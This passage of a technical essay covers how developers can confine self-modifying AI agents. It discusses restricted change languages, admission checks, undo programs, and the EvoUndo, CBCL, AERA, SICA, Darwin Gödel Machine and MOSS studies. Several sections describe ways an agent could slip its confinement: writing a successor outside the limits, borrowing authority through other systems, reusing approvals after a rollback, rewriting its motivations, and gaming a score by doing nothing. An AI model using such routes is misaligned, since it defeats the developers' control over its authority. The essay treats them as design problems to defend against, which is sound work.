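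*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) handles this uncertainty by having the agent list, with each edit, the failures the edit should fix and the things it might break. In the next round the system compares these predictions with the results and reverses the edit if the predicted fixes don't appear. These predictions resemble the stated effect of a Stitch tactic, except that the agent makes them.

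Developers need to be able to undo changes that passed the admission check days or weeks ago. The interpreter deletes the draft when a change program fails, but deleting a draft can't undo these changes because the host system has already adopted them.

### Getting the old timeout back

Suppose the help-desk agent's timeout is 30 seconds and a change program runs `set_timeout(60)`. The command produces the same configuration whatever the old timeout was, so nobody can work out the old value from the new configuration. If the interpreter saves the old value before it writes the new one, undoing the change is easy.

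The agent could instead submit an undo program, such as `set_timeout(30)`, along with the change. This works only if the timeout is still 30 when the change runs. If a developer lowers it to 20 while the proposal waits for approval, the undo program will restore the wrong number. A correct undo program has to refer to whatever value the interpreter saved.

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, use the same change from 30 to 60 to explain what makes a change recoverable. Let *s* be the state before the change, *m* the change, *w* a program that saves information beforehand, and *u* the undo program. Then the requirement is

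*u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*)) ≃ *s*

for the states *s* in which the change might run, not just the one for which the agent wrote it. The sign ≃ means that the two states are the same apart from irrelevant details such as time stamps. If the setting didn't exist before the change, *u* has to delete it. And if the change opens a network connection, *u* also needs a receipt that identifies the connection, because there was nothing to save beforehand.

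Other changes need more careful undo programs. Many harnesses pass each request through *middleware*, a chain of small programs that run in a fixed order. If an agent adds a rate-limiting program to the front of the chain, the undo program must remove it and leave the others in their original order.

### The EvoUndo experiments

Sah and colleagues gave 600 tasks to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For each task, the model had one attempt to write a change to a simulated harness and the programs for saving and restoring. In 122 cases, the change didn't accomplish the task. The other 478 changes were useful, but 197 of them (41%) failed the recovery check.

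The check ran each change and its undo program on 50 starting states. The undo program had to restore all 10 of the states that the researchers used to give the model feedback. Another 20 states resembled those 10, and the remaining 20 had unfamiliar features such as new settings or extra middleware. The undo program had to restore at least 19 states in each group of 20.

| What the change affected | Useful changes | Failed the recovery check |
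|---|---|---|
| settings | 96 | 0 |
| tools | 85 | 47 |
| middleware | 76 | 75 |
| event listeners (code that runs when something happens) | 100 | 9 |
| files and network connections | 61 | 35 |
| several of these at once | 60 | 31 |

This is encouraging for a language like the help desk's. All the useful changes to settings were recoverable at the first attempt, but almost none of the changes to middleware were.

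Next, Sah and colleagues let the model try to repair the 197 failures. It had four tries at each and could revise how to save and restore, but not the change itself. They compared two recovery languages. The smaller can save and restore settings, prompts, tools and request routing. The larger also covers middleware, listeners, files and network connections, and can undo several connected changes in a given order.

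They also varied the feedback after a failed try. Brief feedback told the model which parts of the harness the change affected and how often recovery worked. Detailed feedback added the exact places where the restored state was wrong and the order in which the change had made its effects. This gives four combinations, and Sah and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 96 of the 197 failures:

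| Feedback | Recovery language | gpt-oss-120b, all 197 | gpt-oss-120b, the 96 | Qwen3.8-27B, the 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brief | smaller | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| detailed | smaller | 38 | 38 | 26 |
| brief | larger | 180 | 85 | 53 |
| detailed | larger | 167 | 80 | 64 |

The larger language made by far the biggest difference. Some of this follows from the design, since a fixed procedure that Sah and colleagues call an oracle could repair only 48 of the 197 failures in the smaller language, against 191 in the larger one. The smaller language had no suitable operation for most of the failures, so better feedback could not have made them repairable. When the model had detailed feedback and the smaller language, 290 of its 691 answers used an operation that existed only in the larger language, and the runtime refused all 290.

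Where the smaller language was sufficient, detailed feedback raised the number of repairs from 0 to 38 out of 48. With the larger language, it lowered gpt-oss-120b's total from 180 to 167. In some of the cases solved only with brief feedback, the model given detailed feedback restored things in the wrong order or left out steps. This harm may be specific to gpt-oss-120b, since Qwen did better with detailed feedback in both languages. But Qwen's experiment also forced the output into a fixed format, so the two experiments differed in more than the model. Both models benefited from a suitable language.

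With 180 repairs, 461 of the 478 useful changes were recoverable. The count of 461 may be slightly too high, because the model's feedback included summary results from the forty states that were meant to be hidden.

In a further test, Sah and colleagues kept the hidden states fully separate and used 300 new tasks and the larger language. They tested each undo program on 100 hidden states, and varied how many other states it had to restore perfectly before they accepted it. When they required two, 16.8% of the accepted programs later failed on the hidden states. When they required twenty, none of the 105 accepted programs failed, though a true failure rate of almost 3% could still produce that result by chance.

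The stricter gate also lowered the share of tasks with a correct, accepted undo program from 49.7% to 35.0%. It rejected 47 programs that would have met the standard on the hidden states, 32 of them for event listeners. Such losses are hard to avoid if one failure is enough for rejection. If a program works in 96% of states and the tests are independent, it has a 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% chance of passing all twenty, compared with 92% for two. A help desk that can do without most changes is probably better off with 35% and few mistakes. All 50 changes to settings still passed the strict gate.

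### Saving only what a change touches

A much simpler alternative to EvoUndo is to restore a *snapshot*, a copy of the old state made before the change, which requires no undo program. Sah and colleagues tested two kinds of snapshot on the 300 new tasks. After the first change, they made a second, legitimate one in another part of the harness, then tried to undo only the first.

| Method | Second change in another part | Second change in the same part | Average storage |
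|---|---|---|---|
| snapshot of the whole state | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 1,165 bytes |
| snapshot of the values that the change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 | 178 bytes |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 | 394 bytes |

A snapshot of the whole state can't pass this test, because restoring it also removes the second change. Suppose the help-desk agent raises its timeout on Monday, and on Tuesday a developer routes complaints to staff. If someone restores Monday's snapshot on Wednesday to undo the timeout change, the agent will answer complaints again. Whole-state snapshots are fine for undoing the latest change or for deliberately returning to Monday's state.

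The snapshot of affected values did better than EvoUndo on both tests, and EvoUndo did not succeed on any task where this snapshot failed. The snapshot also took less space and needed no language model. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that it is the stronger method when the host system knows exactly which values a change affects and can copy and restore them.

Both methods had trouble when the second change affected the same part of the harness. Suppose the middleware chain is [A], the first change makes it [L, A], and the second makes it [L, A, B]. Undoing the first change should give [A, B], but restoring the saved chain [A] would lose B. Sometimes no result is obviously correct. If the agent raises the timeout from 10 to 30 on Monday and from 30 to 60 on Tuesday, undoing only Monday's change could reasonably leave it at 10 or 60. The host system can at least detect that the timeout is no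 longer the 30 that Monday's change wrote, and refer the decision to a developer.

A change language makes the better kind of snapshot easy, because the developers know which field each host function writes. The interpreter can save that field before each call and undo the program by restoring the saved fields in reverse order. The oracle in the EvoUndo study worked much like this. It used no language model and repaired 191 of the 197 failures, more than gpt-oss-120b did in any of the four combinations. The oracle had information that the model lacked, but an interpreter also has the most important parts of it, namely the change program and the state before the change.

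Undoing a change gets harder if the language allows arbitrary code. A self-written tool that runs a shell command may affect files that nobody thought to save. Some things, such as a live connection to another computer, can't be copied. The connection depends on both ends, so an undo program has to close it and perhaps open a new one. EvoUndo is meant for such cases, but its experiments don't show that it does better there, because the simulated harness fits in memory and is easy to copy.

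Operating systems have tools that can save whole running processes, which helps when nobody knows what a program affected. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores files and processes together with the agent's context, which is the text the model receives as input. If the context were not restored, the model would continue from a transcript in which the undone change was still in place. The agent still keeps some information from the abandoned attempt so that it may do better next time.

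### Effects that no undo reaches

Undo can also reduce the need for approval. Eisenach and colleagues let L3M's agents edit files without approval because a journal records the edits and the runtime can reverse them. But this reasoning applies only to what the host system controls. If the help-desk agent switches on refunds on Monday and a developer undoes the change on Wednesday, the undo restores the configuration but doesn't recover the refunds customers received in those two days.

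A complete record of changes would show who could pay refunds and when, but not which refunds the agent paid. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, therefore recommends linking every outside effect to the internal records that led to it. A developer who finds a bad change could then list its consequences and deal with them one by one. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back.

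Some outside effects can be reversed more fully than others. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip. The agent can cancel a provisional flight reservation for a refund and the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation e-mail. The usual remedy is *compensation*, a second action that makes up for the first, such as a cancellation or a repayment. For an e-mail, the best compensation is a second e-mail with an apology.

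The safest method is to delay external effects until it is clear that the change will stay. *Cordon* (2026) does this for agents' actions by holding external effects until the whole transaction has passed its checks. Only local state gets a true rollback. A help desk could do the same during a trial of a new version by queuing its refunds and replies for a day. Customers would wait longer, so the delay makes more sense for refunds than for replies about a broken printer.

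Compensation also requires support from the external system. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that most external systems are designed for careful, infrequent requests from humans. An agent that triggers a payment by mistake can usually rely only on a compensating action and an identification number that stops the system from carrying out the same request twice. If the bank's reply never arrives, the help desk doesn't know whether the customer got the refund, and asking for the money back would be a mistake if the payment never went through.

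*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes cases in which an agent's compensation successfully reverses an effect, but a consequence outside the agent's reach remains. For instance, a customer may have spent a refund before the help desk asked for it back, and the host system's logs would not show this.

*Always-On Agents* warns that a rollback may restore authority that an agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves one refund, the agent pays it, and a developer then restores a snapshot taken after the approval but before the payment. The agent can then pay the refund again. The list of used approvals should therefore be stored where a rollback cannot change it. A rollback could also restore permissions that developers have withdrawn since the snapshot, so the record of withdrawals should be stored there too, and a restored version should have to pass the current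 admission check before it runs again.

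## Letting the agent extend the language

The admission check and the saved fields both rely on a fixed list of commands, which eventually becomes too limiting. An agent may write the same few lines every week and benefit from a shorter form, or it may need a command that its developers didn't think of. Some extensions are harmless, but others would remove the restriction altogether.

### Names, host functions and the interpreter

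Suppose the help-desk agent keeps having trouble with the slow search server. If the language allows definitions, the agent can give the remedy a name:

```
define slow_server:
    set_timeout(30)
    set_retries(2)
```

From then on the agent can write `slow_server`, and the interpreter replaces the name with the two lines before it runs anything. If expand(*p*) is the program *p* with every name replaced in this way, then

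*J*(*p*, *s*) = *J*(expand(*p*), *s*),

where *J*(*p*, *s*) is again the configuration that results from running *p* on *s*. The expanded program uses only the five original commands, so the agent could have written it without any definitions. Named combinations therefore add no authority.

The admission check must work on the expanded program, because a name can stand for `enable_tool(refund)` without that line appearing in the program. Limits on length should also count expanded commands. From the starting configuration, programs of up to three plain commands can reach 568 configurations. But no configuration is more than ten commands away, so a program of three names that stand for four commands each can reach any of the 8,192. A name must also keep its meaning after approval, because redefining it would change every stored program that uses it.

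A new host function can add authority even if it adds no new configurations. Suppose the help-desk language, which has no command for taking a topic back from staff, gets one called `return_topic`. The number of possible configurations stays at 8,192. But suppose the developers have also switched on every tool and sent all four topics to staff. With the old commands, the agent can then change only the timeout, the retries and the model, which lets it reach 64 configurations. With `return_topic` it can reach 1,024, and it can start answering complaints again without asking anyone. A new host function is harmless if the agent could already cause the same effects, which is the condition L3M imposes on tools that its agents write. Otherwise a developer should decide whether to add it.

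Changing the interpreter is riskier, because it can change what existing programs do without changing their text. If `set_retries` wrote to a different field, `set_retries(0)` would still pass the admission check, but the developers could no longer learn anything about the call's effect from the list of permitted arguments.

In the 1970s the computer scientist Thomas Standish gave these three ways of extending a language the names paraphrase, orthophrase and metaphrase, and *Extensibility in Programming Languages* (2025) still uses his scheme:

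| Extension | Standish's term | Help-desk example | Can authority grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a name for existing commands | paraphrase | `slow_server` | no |
| a new host function | orthophrase | `return_topic` | yes, if it has effects the agent could not cause before |
| a change to the interpreter | metaphrase | another meaning for `set_retries` | yes, possibly up to everything the host process can do |

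### Dialects in CBCL

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a language that allows only paraphrase. Agents use it to message each other and can add vocabulary while they run. The name, short for Common Business Communication Language, comes from a 1982 proposal by John McCarthy. He wanted a language in which programs that could only order by stock number might later learn to ask about prices.

CBCL has eight core message types, including `tell`, `ask` and `reply`. A *dialect* is a named set of further types, each with a template that turns it into core messages. In simplified notation, one of O'Connor's examples looks like this:

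```
dialect logistics
    limits: nesting 16, expansion 4096 characters, checking 1000 ms
    track-shipment(id, route, priority)
        -> tell tracking-service:
               shipment-request(id, route, priority or "normal")
```

To locate package PKG-123, an agent can now send a short `track-shipment` message. The receiver's software expands it into a `tell` message for the tracking service and sets the priority to "normal" because the sender didn't specify one. A dialect definition is an ordinary CBCL message, so one agent can teach a dialect to another by sending its definition, and the same parser reads definitions and other messages.

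Before installing a dialect, the receiver checks it against three rules. No template may refer to itself, directly or through other templates. The dialect must declare limits no higher than 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of checking time. It may not redefine any of the eight core types. Templates can insert arguments, choose among a fixed number of cases and join pieces, but they have no loops. The software also expands each message only once, so a template that referred to itself probably couldn't run forever even without the ban on recursion.

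The size limit would catch the doubling definitions `d1` to `d40`, which satisfy the first rule. If a change language expanded them fully, `d14` would already be too long, because it stands for 16,384 commands of at least one character each.

O'Connor's main theorem is that CBCL's messages form a *deterministic context-free language* however many dialects an agent installs. A parser can read such a language from left to right without guessing, using a single stack as its memory. Every message then has exactly one structure, so two agents with different parsers should agree on it.

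This isn't obvious, because combining two such languages can destroy the property. For example, one language might contain every string of *n* a's followed by *n* b's, and another every string of *n* a's followed by 2*n* b's. A parser for either language alone can put the a's on its stack and match them against the b's. A parser for both can't determine, when it reaches the first b, whether to match each a with one b or two. If every string began with a label for its language, the parser could select the right rule from the start.

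CBCL uses such labels. Agents may write a dialect's message types only inside a wrapper that begins with `lang` and the dialect's name, so the parser can select the right rules before it reaches the message types. The proof then goes by induction. The core language has the property, and adding a labelled dialect preserves it, so it holds after any finite number of additions. An agent must not have two dialects with the same name, so CBCL rejects a new dialect if its name is already taken by one with different content.

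O'Connor checked the proof and 175 other theorems in Lean. These theorems apply to the Lean version of the software. The version for practical use is about 11,000 lines of Rust, and O'Connor relies on tests to show that its parser behaves the same way. Checking a full dialect for recursion took under two microseconds, so an agent could repeat the check as often as needed.

The same three rules would suit the help desk, with the five commands as the protected core. The agent could define `slow_server` but couldn't redefine `set_timeout`. The rules would also exclude some useful definitions. O'Connor mentions that a template can't add up the items on an invoice or check that a reply belongs to an earlier message.

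CBCL restricts only the messages between agents, not the agents' own code. An agent that receives a well-formed request can still do anything its tools allow, including rewriting itself. CBCL also can't determine what a message means. Two companies may expand `track-shipment` identically, while one takes "normal" to mean two days and the other two weeks. A dialect can include examples with their expected expansions, so the receiver can check that its own software produces the same text. This check catches a faulty template, but it would miss the companies' disagreement over "normal" because their expansions match.

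### Growing by small models in AERA

CBCL's templates stay as their authors wrote them. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, an architecture for systems that write most of their own code from experience, in a language called Replicode. According to the project's website, OpenAERA, its small team has neither fully implemented nor fully explored Replicode.

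An AERA system has a fixed part, the *executive*, which runs a growing collection of *models*. These have nothing to do with language models. Each one is a small rule that connects two patterns, such as:

```
left:   the hand is at position x, and the system moves it by d
right:  the hand is at position y
guard:  y = x + d
```

The executive can use this rule both to predict results and to choose commands. If the hand is at 20 and the system moves it by 30, the rule predicts it will end up at 50. To get the hand from 20 to 50, the executive solves the equation for *d* and gets a command to move it by 30.

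The system writes a new model when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal unexpectedly. It looks through recent events for a possible cause and builds a rule from what it finds. The equations must be linear and follow one of a few templates in the executive, so the system can fill in variables and constants but can't create another kind of equation.

The system admits new models without checking whether they are good. It gives each model a reliability, equal to its number of correct predictions divided by one more than its total number of predictions. One correct prediction out of one gives 1/2, and nine out of ten give 9/11, or about 0.82. Unproven models therefore have little influence at first. If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, it makes predictions only for its own evaluation. If its reliability falls below a second threshold, the executive deletes it.

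Nivel and colleagues tested the system S1 by letting it watch two people talk in a virtual room and then take the place of either one. In the first experiment, an interviewer asked the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns, and then made no errors in either role. The second experiment was a conversation about recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar supplied in advance. S1 needed about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns, of observation, and they again found no errors.

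This is a lot of behaviour from rules with linear equations, but the test conditions were favourable and the researchers weren't testing safety. In the first experiment, the people in the room were two of S1's developers, and the researchers judged errors by inspecting videos of sessions that lasted minutes.

S1's authority hardly changed while it learned. In the first experiment, its basic physical commands were moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, and its models could only arrange these in new ways. Yet it went from doing almost nothing with them to performing one side of an interview. When the permitted commands are useful, we can therefore infer little about an agent's behaviour from a limit on its authority.

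Nivel and colleagues argue that AERA needs no shield against destructive rewriting, because it adds and removes only very small parts and experience eliminates the bad ones. But experience eliminates models that predict badly, so a model that correctly predicts that some unwanted action will earn a reward would become more reliable each time.

For this reason the designers also prevented the system from rewriting how it manages its basic motivations, since a system that could do so might escape its constraints. The paper isn't entirely consistent on this point, because it also allows a system to lower the priority of some basic goals, which can express constraints, when computing power runs short. The designers had implemented this feature but did not use it in S1. They also expected that a system could eventually compile frequently used models into machine code, so that they would no longer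 run in the interpreter. A system that depends on its fixed part for confinement would need separate checks for both features.

### Programs that can change their own interpretation

Brian Smith's language 3-Lisp gives a program access to its interpreter. Smith used the word *reflection* for a program's knowledge of its own text and of the context in which it runs. Wand and Friedman (1988) explain in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* that every 3-Lisp program runs on an interpreter that is also written in 3-Lisp. That interpreter therefore runs on another interpreter, and so on without end. This tower of interpreters is a way of describing the language, since a real computer can run only finitely many levels.

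An ordinary procedure runs on the same level as the program that calls it, but a *reflective* procedure runs one level higher, alongside the interpreter, and can inspect and change the caller's code and variables as data. *3-lisp*, a short description with a working implementation, calls this a very general way to extend a language. A programmer can use it to add a debugger or a new kind of loop without changing the underlying software.

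In a change language, the interpreter's level also contains the step counter and the draft configuration. A change program with reflective access to them could set its own budget. Developers could still confine it by keeping the counter, the draft and the host functions in an underlying layer, written in another language, that the program can't access. The program could then reinterpret itself freely, but every real effect would still pass through that layer. Developers could conclude much less from reading the program, though, because its text would no longer determine its meaning.

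Cazzola and Shaqiri (2017) developed a similar idea for languages in general. They call an interpreter *open* if a developer can inspect and alter the parts of the language, and the state of a running program, through a controlled interface. Each part *k* of the language is a pair, *c*ₖ = (synₖ, semₖ), where synₖ is how the part looks and semₖ is what it does. Replacing semₖ alone changes the meaning of existing programs. If a developer makes the plus sign mean subtraction just before the interpreter reaches 1 + 2 + 3, the result is −4. The developer can also change a single occurrence, so altering only the second plus sign gives 0.

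Cazzola and Shaqiri had good uses in mind, such as debugging a program or adapting an interpreter to a task its designers hadn't foreseen. They wanted developers to keep the adapting code separate from the program it affects. For a self-modifying agent, authority should be separated too, so that developers can use the interface but the agent can't. The agent could perhaps use a narrow part of it, such as choosing between two sorting methods that the developers have tested, but this would amount to one more command with a fixed list of arguments.

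### A command that takes free text

Developers can lose predictability without touching the interpreter at all. Suppose the help-desk language gets a sixth command, `set_prompt`, which replaces one paragraph of the agent's standing instructions with a text of 200 characters. A keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so the number of possible arguments is

95²⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁹⁵.

The first five commands have twenty arguments in total.

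The main difficulty with `set_prompt` is that a language model interprets its argument. The model works like a second interpreter behind the language's own, and nobody has written down its rules. The number of possible arguments matters less. A command that accepted any whole number of up to 200 digits would have 10²⁰⁰ arguments, but a developer could deal with all of them by treating everything above 60 as 60.

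`set_prompt` does well by the standards that apply to the other commands, because it finishes in one step, writes to one field, and the interpreter can undo it by restoring the old text. However, while the grammar still limits the agent's authority, it no longer limits how the agent behaves within that authority. Suppose the new prompt is "Keep complaining customers happy, whatever it takes." If the refund tool is off, the agent still can't pay anyone. If it is on, the agent may become much more generous, or it may just apologise more, and no grammar rule can show which.

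O'Connor writes that determining whether an arbitrary message in natural language will cause harm requires solving undecidable problems. This claim is too strong for prompts of 200 characters and a fixed model with replies of limited length, because there are finitely many cases and a computer could in principle run them all. In practice, no computer could run 10³⁹⁵ prompts, and the developers would also need a definition of harm that a program can apply.

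O'Connor also argues that CBCL helps against hidden instructions because its parser never confuses a definition with the content of a message. That is true of the parser, but a `tell` message can contain an ordinary English sentence, and a language model that later reads the sentence may still follow it. The name `slow_server` is also free text if the harness includes it in the list of commands it gives the model. Developers can avoid that by having the interpreter number the definitions.

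One remedy is to replace the free text with a template:

```
Answer in at most [2, 4, 6, 8] sentences.
Use a [plain, friendly, formal] tone.
```

This gives twelve prompts, and the developers can try each one on real mail. Every gap needs its own list of permitted words. A gap for "any product name" should accept only names from the catalogue, because otherwise it would allow free text again.

A menu allows more variety. The developers write, say, twenty paragraphs, and the agent selects up to three, which the harness always puts in the same order. This gives 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 possible prompts. Trying each on fifty letters takes 67,550 runs of the model, or about eight days at ten seconds a run. The agent can use only what is already on the menu, but it can suggest a new sentence, which a developer can then add.

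If the agent must write its own text, the developers have to rely on tests. Suppose a new prompt handles 300 test letters without a serious mistake. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have only a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of doing so, provided the letters are independent and resemble future mail. The result is useful evidence about common mistakes, but very little evidence about a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 letters or about a letter from someone trying to cause one.

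Tests miss rare failures, so developers who allow free text should set the other limits as if the agent might write the worst possible prompt. If the refund tool can pay at most 50 euros per customer and 500 euros a day, the worst prompt costs 500 euros a day until somebody notices.

### Building a successor

The deepest objection is that an agent able to write code doesn't need to modify itself. It can write a new agent without the change language and leave its own code untouched. Making the core files read-only doesn't help, because the new agent has its own files. A designer might reply that the agent may write code but may not use it to replace parts of itself. That rule depends on what counts as part of the agent, which is hard to define for a program that can start other programs.

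The objection has become more practical as agents do more software work. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a scale of increasing autonomy that Anthropic describes. Agents that delegate work to other agents already exist, and agents that design and train their own successors are at the far end of the scale.

The help-desk agent is unlikely to do this. It could write a program in a letter to a customer, but it has no tool to run the program. The objection is serious for a coding agent, whose job is to write and run programs.

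The restriction can still hold if authority belongs to a role in the host system rather than to the code. At the help desk, the role includes receiving customers' mail and holding the refund token. An agent may then write any successor, but the successor starts without access to the mail or the token. Giving the role to a different program is a change to the host system, so it has to pass the admission check like any other change. McCann's rule that starting a program is itself an effect leads to the same result.

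Everything the agent starts must also obey the containment rule. The rule must cover easily overlooked kinds of authority, such as access to a language model, a budget for computing time, and the right to start further programs. Training a new model takes data and a great deal of computing power, so an agent whose budget doesn't cover these can't train one alone.

Budgets need a stricter rule than permissions do. If an agent with 10,000 steps could start ten successors with 10,000 steps each, it would multiply its budget by ten. The successors should therefore share the agent's remaining steps, so that *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … ≤ *n*, where *n* is the number of steps remaining and *n*ᵢ is the share of successor *i*.

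The successor must not be able to gain authority through other systems beyond what it was given. If another agent at the company can change customer records and accepts requests from anyone, the successor can change those records too, whatever its own permissions are. A developer who uses a laptop to run a program the agent wrote also gives that program the developer's own authority. No change language can prevent that, so such code needs the same review as any other outside software.

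If all these conditions hold, the successor can do only what the original agent could already do, though it may do it much better. The developers could list the help-desk agent's 8,192 configurations, but they have no such list for a successor written in a general-purpose language, even if it has the same authority. Developers who need that kind of predictability would have to keep the agent from running general-purpose code. They could reasonably do this for a help-desk agent, but not for a coding agent, which has to run such code to do its job.

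## What restriction costs and what it buys

Developers who keep an agent from running general-purpose code give up every improvement that needs such code. To state the exchange exactly, let R(*L*) be the set of all agents that a given agent can turn itself into with change programs in the language *L*. If a small language *S* is part of a larger language *L*, then R(*S*) ⊆ R(*L*), and two things follow:

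- The best agent in R(*L*) is at least as good as the best agent in R(*S*).
- Whatever is true of every agent in R(*L*) is also true of every agent in R(*S*), but the reverse doesn't hold.

With the five help-desk commands, for example, no customer waits more than four minutes for a search, but this would no longer hold if `set_timeout` accepted any number. Restriction also makes programs easier to check. A checker that is right about every program in *L* is also right about every program in *S*, and developers can often write a checker for *S* even when Rice's theorem rules one out for *L*.

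Restriction makes some useful properties worse, though. Developers can undo a change only if the language contains a program that undoes it, and a smaller language contains fewer programs. This is why Sah and colleagues could repair so few failures with their smaller recovery language. The best agent in R(*L*) is useful only if a search finds it, and a search limited to twenty attempts may well find a better agent in the smaller language than in the larger one. Only experiments can show which language produces better agents in practice.

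### Agents that rewrite their own Python

The best-known evidence for leaving self-modification unrestricted comes from two 2025 systems that edit their own Python code. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe one of them, SICA, in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. SICA uses no special language for its changes. In each round, the best version so far reads an archive of earlier versions and their scores, chooses an improvement and writes it into a new version. The underlying models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stay the same.

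The main test used 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks from open-source projects, and 50 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000.

| SICA version | SWE-bench Verified subset | LiveCodeBench subset | Cost per problem, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | $1.91 |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | $2.70 |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | $2.03 |
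| 13 | 27% | 61% | $1.66 |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | $2.20 |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | $1.70 |

The rise from 17% to 53% is large but uneven. With only 50 problems, chance can easily move a score by seven points. A bad version like number 13 does no lasting damage, because each round starts from the best version so far, not necessarily the latest.

At first SICA could change a file only by rewriting the whole file. It wrote itself tools that replace part of a file and, in round nine, a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. A menu of settings would have included these tools only if a developer had already thought of them. But the tools only read and edit files that the agent could already read and edit, so a language like L3M's, which allows computation but limits effects, could probably express them. SICA's result is therefore a good argument against a language of five commands but a much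 weaker one against limits on authority.

In a separate run on competition mathematics and science questions, SICA hardly improved. The main agent often just handed the problem to a stronger reasoning model, so a better harness could add little.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise, from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified over 80 rounds. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the system went from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system keeps every version that compiles and can still edit code, and it sometimes continues from a weaker one because a change that looks useless now may help later. The researchers chose Python because it is Turing-complete.

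Neither experiment included an agent confined to a smaller language, so neither shows how much of the gain depended on using an unrestricted one. Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and in the other, the system always continued from the newest version. Both did worse than the full system, but both also wrote unrestricted Python. Even the full system can't edit the procedure that stores versions and chooses which one to continue from.

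If the agent may write any code, a lot depends on how the developers score the results. SICA's score is

*U* = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s),

with cost and time capped at $10 and 300 seconds. An agent that gave up on every problem at once would score 0.5. By its average figures, the first version of SICA scored only about 0.6. A slightly different weighting might have rewarded an agent for rewriting itself to do nothing.

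SWE-bench Verified has since lost credibility. According to The Decoder, OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed". The scores of SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine are therefore weak evidence of how good these agents were. Their improvement is somewhat more trustworthy, because the models had memorised the same problems before and after the agents modified themselves, although a better harness may also help a model use what it has memorised.

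### Faults that prompts can't reach

An agent may also need more freedom to repair itself. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many self-improving agents can change only text such as prompts, skills and memory, while some faults are in the harness's source code. If the harness sends a message to the wrong place or runs two steps in the wrong order, a new prompt won't fix it. The MOSS system therefore lets an agent rewrite its own source code through an outside coding agent, and tests the result in fresh containers before the user approves it.

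The MOSS experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the model. It had four test tasks, made up of two audit tasks in both Chinese and English. The agent had been bundling several lookups into one shell command, and the harness returned merged results that the agent couldn't properly separate. MOSS added 177 lines of code to the harness. The new code attaches a hint to merged results and blocks bundled commands, so the agent has to make its lookups one at a time.

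| Task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| service-deadline audit, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| service-deadline audit, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| restocking check, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| restocking check, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| average | 0.25 | 0.61 |

A score of 0.75 counts as a pass, so only the English restocking task passed on average. The same four tasks were used to find the fault and to measure the repair, so we don't know whether the new code helps or harms anything else. Each task had only three runs, and the gap between the two restocking versions suggests considerable noise.

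The case study also doesn't show that a prompt couldn't have fixed this fault. An instruction to make each lookup separately might have helped, but Cai and colleagues don't report testing one. Their general claim is still right for some faults, since a prompt can't repair a program that loses messages.

They give four reasons to prefer source code: it is Turing-complete, it can do everything that text edits can do, it takes effect whether or not the model follows instructions, and its effect doesn't fade as the model's context fills up. Only the first two are reasons to prefer unrestricted code. The other two also apply to a restricted command like `set_timeout(30)`, which takes effect whether or not the model follows instructions and works just as well after a month. Developers could add a sixth command, `forbid_bundled_lookups`, but they would first have to know about the fault.

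Each change also takes more work to check when the agent is less restricted. MOSS runs up to seven stages per attempt, including two reviews, and must build a new container and run every task several times. The help desk's admission check only looks up three lines in a table.

### Searches with a limited vocabulary

The main experimental case for restriction comes from programs that search for good agent designs. ADAS, by Hu, Lu and Clune, has a model write new agents as code and keeps the good ones in an archive. AFlow (2024) searches for *workflows*, the arrangements of model calls that an agent uses, and supplies ready-made operators such as Review, Revise and Ensemble (which combines several answers). MermaidFlow (2025) restricts the search further by having its model write each workflow in Mermaid, a text notation for flowcharts, using a short list of node types.

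Each node in a diagram has an input type and an output type. To insert a node *v* between *a* and *b*, the edit must satisfy

out(*a*) = in(*v*) and out(*v*) = in(*b*).

The rules forbid, for example, placing a node that expects several solutions directly after one that produces a test result. They also forbid cycles, so a workflow can't loop forever. If the model breaks a rule, a checker rejects the diagram and the model tries again.

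*MermaidFlow* compares these systems with the same model, GPT-4o mini, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems:

| System | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| model alone | 87.6 | 46.3 | 87.5 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| ADAS | 88.4 | 43.2 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 73.2 |
| AFlow | 90.1 | 52.8 | 90.1 | 81.7 | 78.7 |
| MermaidFlow | 92.4 | 55.4 | 92.9 | 82.3 | 80.7 |

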